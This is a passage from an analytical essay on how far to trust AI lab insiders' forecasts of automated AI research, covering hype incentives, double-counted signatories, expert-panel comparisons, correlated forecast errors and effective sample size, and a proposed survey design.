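Even Saunders, who had technical experience, based his Senate testimony about progress partly on OpenAI's o1 model, which the company had announced days earlier, seven months after he left. He could still interpret it better than most people, but an academic could have told senators about the same model.

The second premise is weaker, because seeing what a model does today is different from predicting what its successors will do. Joseph himself wrote that he wasn't sure whether or where the trend would stop. Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google, wrote that progress has kept surprising her in recent years, however often she updates her predictions. Max Kaufmann of Anthropic said things were moving much faster than he had expected a year earlier.

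These are admissions of having expected too little, whereas Amodei expected too much when he predicted that AI would write 90% of code. A policymaker therefore can't correct for insiders' mistakes by moving every date two years later. It makes more sense to check how a particular person's earlier predictions turned out, which is possible only for the few who have published specific forecasts.

### Honesty and hype

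Critics most often attack the third premise, usually by arguing that labs exaggerate to attract customers and investors. The Next Web describes a related suspicion that big labs want regulation because it would keep smaller competitors out. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, accused the signatories of bad faith: "It is their company. They could just stop."

A company can sincerely want every lab to slow down and still refuse to go first, if it expects less careful rivals to take the lead. So Anthropic's continued training of models doesn't prove that its warnings are fake. Sinofsky still has a point about how strongly its leaders hold their beliefs. If they were nearly certain that AI would escape their control next year, being overtaken by a rival would seem minor by comparison. Their decision to continue suggests that they think the danger is less likely, or that they can reduce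 it by staying ahead.

The better reply to the hype objection is that some insiders speak against their own interests. Coxon gave up Anthropic stock by resigning when he did. Zhao signed the letter the same day his chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival labs' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Neither had an obvious financial reason to exaggerate. This reply is weaker for Anthropic's signatories, because their chief executive had signed the letter and their company publicly supported it. That backing may be one reason so many of them signed, although OpenAI also endorsed the letter and a much smaller share of its staff signed.

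The lawsuit shows that executives' warnings can also create legal risk. But Altman in 2015 and Musk in 2014 couldn't have expected their remarks to be used in a 2026 lawsuit, so the suit doesn't make those remarks more credible. A similar warning from an executive now would be better evidence of sincerity, but executives may give fewer of them if company lawyers conclude that frank statements about risk are too useful to plaintiffs.

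Companies can get into trouble for leaving a risk out of a prospectus, so they tend to list even remote ones. The plaintiffs quote Anthropic's warning that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe. Anthropic may well believe this, but it would have had a legal reason to include the warning even if it thought such a catastrophe very unlikely.

Insiders can also mislead people by understating progress, as Brinsa's comparison of Anthropic's public and private August reports shows.

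### How much the insiders agree

Tyler Johnston, who runs an AI watchdog group, told Nolan that "such strong consensus" across rival companies was a warning people should heed. The signatories agreed about building tools, but their comments on dates range from two years to ten. About 96% of staff at the three organizations with the most signatories had not signed by the end of the first day. Some of them surely agreed but hadn't seen the letter or worried about their careers, and others may have thought it was alarmist, but nobody has counted either group.

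Some signatories may also have signed because others did. Lichtenberg describes "information cascades", in which people who see many others endorse a belief copy them instead of relying on their own judgment. The letter's site lists chief scientists and founders first, so a junior engineer who was unsure could reasonably have deferred to them. Her signature would then add little to theirs. Colleagues also influence each other at work, which further reduces how much each signature adds.

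It's also easy to count the same people twice. Coxon, Hubinger, Marks and Robinson all signed the letter in July, as did Korbak, Wang and Balesni, whom OpenAI dismissed in October. Many of the best-known people behind that autumn's warnings had already signed the letter, so a writer who cites both may seem to have two separate groups of alarmed insiders. A William Saunders also appears on the list of signatories as an Anthropic employee. If he is the same William Saunders who testified at the 2024 Senate hearing, citing both the hearing and the letter would count him twice too.

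### How to cite an insider

A policymaker can avoid most of these problems by naming the speaker, their role, the milestone, the date and any condition on the forecast. The table does this for four claims that are easy to cite imprecisely.

| Loose version | Speaker and role | Milestone | Date | Hedge or condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "AI staff say automated research is near" | 1,171 employees of AI companies, in many roles | Automating AI research, undefined | None | Companies "could be close" |
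| "Insider says AGI in three years" | Saunders, who had left OpenAI seven months earlier | AGI, by OpenAI's definition | As early as September 2027 | "Plausible" |
| "Anthropic says AI will build itself by 2028" | Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic | AI R&D with no human involvement | End of 2028 | About 60% |
| "Former OpenAI researcher expects superhuman AI researchers in 2027" | The AI Futures Project, mostly people who never worked at a frontier lab | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | No deliberate slowdown |

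The policymaker should also mention any large financial stake, such as Clark's shares in Anthropic. The condition in the last row matters especially in a debate about slowing AI down. Suppose a senator cites the 2027 forecast in support of a law that limits automated research, the law passes, and no superhuman researcher arrives in 2027. Her opponents might call the forecast a failure, even though it applied only if no such law passed.

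Policymakers can sometimes act without a forecast date. One reader of Mowshowitz's post, who sometimes talks to policymakers, commented that letters like this one are very useful because politicians know they can't judge the technology themselves, and a credible public signal makes it politically safer for them to act. Using the letter this way to support the signatories' request is reasonable. If an international agreement would take three years to prepare, even a 10% chance of needing it by then could justify starting now. But a legislator deciding whether a limit on automated research should take effect in 2027 or 2030 needs forecasts with dates and probabilities, which a thousand signatures can't provide.

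## Whether insiders can be treated as one forecasting group

Averaging the forecasts that lab staff have published probably won't give a legislator reliable dates and probabilities. An average of many forecasts is often more accurate than most of the individual ones, because people's mistakes partly cancel out. But averaging fails when people answer different questions or all make the same mistake, and insiders probably do both.

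### Five tests

An average of insiders' forecasts would be easy to interpret if:

1. insiders all answered the same question;
2. they differed less from each other than from outsiders;
3. they shared relevant information that outsiders lacked;
4. their errors were at least partly independent;
5. someone had scored their earlier forecasts.

The statement "insiders expect automated AI research by 2029" can be true on average and still be a poor guide to what any particular insider thinks. Suppose insiders' dates average 2029 and academics' dates average 2034, with a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of eight years within each group. If the groups are the same size, knowing which group someone belongs to explains only about 9% of the variation in dates.

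Forecasters who share information are less likely to make independent errors. If an unreleased model seems better in daily use than it is, everyone at the lab who uses it will overestimate it, and asking another hundred of them won't reveal the error.

The public evidence does poorly on most of these tests:

| Evidence | Same question about dates | Independent answers | Scored |
|---|---|---|---|
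| Interviews with 25 researchers | No dates requested | Separate interviews, but lab staff discuss the subject at work | No |
| Anthropic's staff surveys | About current models | Colleagues using the same tools | No |
| METR's interviews at Anthropic | About the current pace | Colleagues again | No |
| Lab leaders' predictions | Different milestones | Leaders know each other's dates | Only the few that have come due |
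| Researchers with long timelines | Different milestones | Partly | Mostly not until 2030 or later |
| Warnings of September 2026 | Mostly no dates | Several were replies to Coxon | No |
| *AI 2027* authors | Yes | Shared model and data | Partly, by the authors themselves |
| Open letter of July 2026 | No date | Later signatories could see earlier names | No |

Only the *AI 2027* team repeatedly gave dates for precisely defined milestones, and most of its members never worked at a frontier lab. So nobody can calculate how much insiders' dates vary, or compare that with how much outsiders' dates vary. Collecting more quotations wouldn't help much, because small changes in wording matter. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says that experts give substantially different answers when a survey frames the same question differently.

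### Industry staff on expert panels

The best available comparison comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). LEAP regularly collects forecasts about AI from several hundred experts, as well as from members of the public and "superforecasters", who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. In its first three waves, in 2025, the experts were 76 people from the AI industry, 76 computer scientists, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists.

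*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* compares each pair of these groups on every question where a higher or lower answer clearly means more progress. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and about 20 would be expected by chance. The paper concludes that this result casts doubt on the popular idea that AI company employees expect faster progress than other experts.

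That may be right about the AI industry as a whole, but it's weak evidence about frontier labs. Only 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and Nvidia mainly makes chips. By a standard calculation, comparing those 20 with the other 319 experts would reliably detect only a gap of about two-thirds of a standard deviation or more. If experts' dates had a standard deviation of ten years, lab staff could expect automated research five years earlier than the other experts, and the comparison could easily miss the difference.

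Employees of top labs were also less likely to respond, making up 18% of the people invited but only 8% of those who answered. The institute gave their answers extra weight, which barely changed the main results. But weighting can't correct for any difference between the employees who answered and the colleagues who didn't.

Superforecasters differed from experts more often than the expert groups differed from each other. Superforecasters expected less progress than experts on 26% of forecasts and more on 4%, with no significant difference on the rest. Individual experts disagreed with each other much more than the groups did. A quarter of them gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave 30% or less.

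The panel's latest published dates for human-level AI are from Wave 8, in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert saw an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happened, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Together, the experts' figures imply only about a 40% chance by 2050. The panel's definition is demanding, since AGI has to outperform a top-tenth professional at almost everything in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost. Automated AI research could arrive much earlier, but these answers would be hard to reconcile with Hassabis's forecast of AGI in two to three years.

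Wave 10, in June and July, asked about AI's possible benefits. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, experts and superforecasters both predicted that American chatbot users would want about $450 to give up AI for a month. Neither wave's summary gives separate results for industry staff, so the finding that they resemble other experts is based on answers from 2025, before most of the progress that alarmed people at the labs.

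In a separate survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) recruited more directly from the companies behind frontier models. They compared AI company employees with economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. Differences between the groups were small relative to the disagreement within each one. The median respondent in every group expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year. But someone who expects an automated researcher in 2027 could still forecast 2.5% growth if they think AI will spread slowly through the economy.

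### The 2025 pilot

In a 2025 pilot, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI research more directly. They asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast, meaning that "effective compute" (computing power, adjusted for better algorithms) would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts' median estimate was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%.

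Participants then forecast again, assuming that AI could outperform human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. The medians became 20.5% and 18%, so most of the gap disappeared. The two groups had apparently disagreed mainly about whether AI would become that capable, and much less about how far such AI would speed up progress. The experts' median may have barely moved because they already thought such AI was likely.

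The experts and superforecasters still disagreed strongly about what would happen to society. The pilot asked about four extreme events, including a catastrophe on the scale of COVID-19 and a halving of the world's energy use within a year. For each event, the experts' median probability was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. This gap did not close when they supposed that progress had become three or even ten times as fast.

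With 18 participants, these medians could change a lot if one or two people dropped out. The experts qualified through research or forecasting experience, and METR doesn't identify any of them as lab staff. The method is still worth copying because it could show where forecasters disagree. For example, if an Anthropic researcher and an academic give dates ten years apart, both could be asked to suppose that AI can do a month-long project and then forecast again from there.

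### Why a thousand people can be worth two

Suppose the error in each lab employee's forecast of a date has two parts. One is shared by everyone at the lab, perhaps because internal results look better than they are, and the other is personal. Each part has a standard deviation of three years. Averaging a thousand forecasts almost completely cancels the personal errors but leaves the shared one, so the average is still typically wrong by about three years. Averaging the forecasts of just two people would be equally accurate if their total errors were as large as the employees' but independent of each other.

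In general, n people carry as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent people, where r is the average correlation between two people's errors. This number is called the effective sample size. If each person's error has variance σ², the average of n forecasts has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n. The average of m independent forecasts has variance σ²/m, and the formula gives the m for which the two are equal. In the example, the shared part makes up half of the variance, so r is 0.5 and the effective sample size is 1,000 / 500.5, or about 2.

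| Average correlation between errors | 7 people | 25 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 25 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 4.4 | 7.4 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of r with each other, the effective sample size can never exceed 1/r. When r is 0.3, increasing a sample from 25 people to 1,000 adds almost nothing. It's much better to add people who make different mistakes. Suppose you have a thousand insiders whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, and you add a thousand academics whose errors are just as correlated with each other but have a correlation of only 0.1 with the insiders' errors. The effective sample size rises from 2 to 3.3, whereas adding a million more insiders instead would leave it at 2.

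r measures how similar forecasters' errors are, and nobody knows its value for lab insiders. You can't infer it from how similar their opinions are, because people also agree when they are all right. To estimate it, you need forecasts from the same people on many questions whose answers are now known. The values in the table are only illustrations, but there are several reasons to think the true value is well above zero.

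### Why insiders may make the same mistakes

Belief in rapid progress may affect who stays at a lab as well as who joins. Suppose 60 of a lab's 100 researchers expect automated AI research by 2030 and 40 expect it later. If 10% of the first group and 20% of the second leave each year, and nobody replaces them, the share expecting it by 2030 rises from 60% to 68% in three years without anyone changing their mind. The share could instead fall if the most alarmed people leave first.

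Staff at a lab also own the same stock, which could push many of their forecasts in the same direction, and averaging the forecasts wouldn't remove that bias. People also move between labs, as Coxon and Schulman did from OpenAI to Anthropic, so a similar view at two labs may have come from the same people.

Many forecasters also rely on the same few charts, especially METR's time horizon. A lab researcher in the 2025 interviews extrapolated from it, and so did an expert on the LEAP panel, who expected AI to do weeks or months of work by the late 2020s. The AI Futures Project built its December 2025 model around it. If AI's time horizon is a poor guide to messy research work, all three forecasts could be wrong for the same reason, so they support each other less than they seem to.

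Something similar happened to the 421 people who forecast AI's progress in 2025 for a survey by the AI Digest. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the true figure was $30.4 billion. Epoch AI explains that the survey gave everyone a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was several months out of date. The true starting point for OpenAI and Anthropic alone was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters seem to have assumed that revenue would double or triple, so the old figure made all their forecasts too low. But even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion, so most of the error came from underestimating growth, which was also a shared mistake.

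### Lab culture and accurate testimony

Lambert argued in September 2026 that the labs and San Francisco's competitive AI scene amplify any concern about AI. He recalled the loud safety debates of 2023 and 2024, when the main risks people warned about did not appear when predicted. He said staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were already very anxious a year earlier, and became more so once thousands of agents were working fairly productively inside their own companies. He also quoted Ngo, who complained of "bandwagoning" towards the belief that the singularity is near.

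If Lambert is right, many worried employees provide much less evidence than their number suggests. But he explains why people might become alarmed together without showing that they are wrong. Thousands of agents doing useful research are also a good reason to expect faster progress, regardless of the local culture.

After METR's November report, Mowshowitz made the opposite complaint, that outsiders had discounted accurate testimony. One example is the AI 2027 team, whose August forecasts gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration they later inferred. The LEAP panel is another. In 2025, experts who expected AI to solve a Millennium Prize problem most often cited a January statement by Google DeepMind's chief executive that his company was close to solving one, within "a year or year and a half". Most of the doubters didn't mention this statement, and a few dismissed it as corporate talk.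 The median expert gave a 20% chance of a solution by 2030. In September 2026, a different lab, OpenAI, announced a proof of one of the problems, only slightly later than the chief executive had predicted.

Outsiders are sometimes right to discount what labs say. Another panellist called Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code "a fantastic dud", which was fair for the software industry as a whole. I think Lambert and Mowshowitz are each mostly right, but about different kinds of statement. METR's report supports what insiders said about the pace of research at the time. Nobody can yet check insiders' forecasts for 2028, so a shared culture can more easily distort them.

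### What the scored forecasts show

Outside experts have mostly predicted slower progress than has occurred. In late 2025, the median LEAP expert predicted that the best AI would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, though on a set of only 15 problems, so the jump is less dramatic than it sounds.

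In Wave 8, experts expected AI's time horizon at 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and superforecasters expected 3.5. METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey had closed. The two groups made almost the same forecast, so combining them would have done little to correct the error.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* also found that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions they had answered in 2022.

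None of these studies publishes a separate score for lab staff. Even if one did, a year of scores might not show whose long-term forecasts to trust. Epoch AI found that people in the AI Digest survey who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast 2025 about as accurately as those who expected it later.

### Differences between labs and within them

Anthropic's staff signed the July letter at about three times the rate of OpenAI's. They also report larger gains from AI, although the two labs asked different questions.

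The answers vary at least as much within a single lab as between labs. The 16 Anthropic staff surveyed about Opus 4.6 gave productivity estimates that differed about sixfold, and an anonymous employee described colleagues debating whether AI would improve itself beyond human control in two years or four. Dates from leaders at three rival labs span a similar range, from March 2028 (OpenAI's target) to late 2029 (Hassabis). The comparison is rough because those dates concern different milestones, but I see no good evidence that knowing someone's employer would help much in predicting their date.

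Staff at different labs have access to different information. An Anthropic researcher knows little about OpenAI's unreleased models, and vice versa. Asking people at several labs is therefore more useful than asking more people at one, as long as they aren't all extrapolating from the same public chart.

### A better survey

A survey could test all of this by asking staff at all five frontier labs, academics and superforecasters the same questions in the same month. It should use fixed milestones, such as Automated Coder and Superhuman AI Researcher, and ask for dates with and without a deliberate slowdown. Participants should give the probability that each milestone is reached by the end of each year, and the probability that it is never reached. LEAP often collects only the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, which reveal little about the tail of a forecast like Lifland's, which gave a 10%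 chance that Automated Coder would arrive after October 2070.

An outside organisation should run the survey, so that no employer sees individual answers. It should record each person's lab, role, time at the lab, access to unreleased models and approximate stock holdings. These details could easily identify someone, since a lab has only one head of pre-training, so the organisers should publish results only for fairly large groups. Participants should answer before they see anyone else's forecast. LEAP lets its panellists compare their forecasts with others', which may help them learn but probably makes their later answers less independent.

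The organisers should repeat the survey every six months and keep including people after they change jobs, to tell whether forecasts shifted because people changed their minds or because the labs' staff changed.

They should also include questions that will have answers within a year, and score them with a rule that rewards honesty. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance expects a score of 0.21 if she says 70%, and 0.25 if she exaggerates to 90%. LEAP uses rules like this to award prizes for accuracy. But the prizes are tiny next to the average Anthropic employee's $44 million in shares, so anonymity probably does more to encourage honest answers.

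The short-term questions should be ones on which people who forecast early dates disagree with people who forecast late ones. The two groups may not disagree about a benchmark score, as the AI Digest survey showed. Better questions would be about METR's next estimate of how much AI is speeding up a lab, or the share of a lab's research that AI leads.

After a few rounds, the organisers could estimate how correlated insiders' errors are, at least on short-term questions. If that correlation, r, were 0.1, a survey of 200 insiders would be about as informative as asking ten independent forecasters, and a policymaker should take its average seriously. If r were 0.5, she would probably learn more from long conversations with two or three well-placed researchers at different labs.
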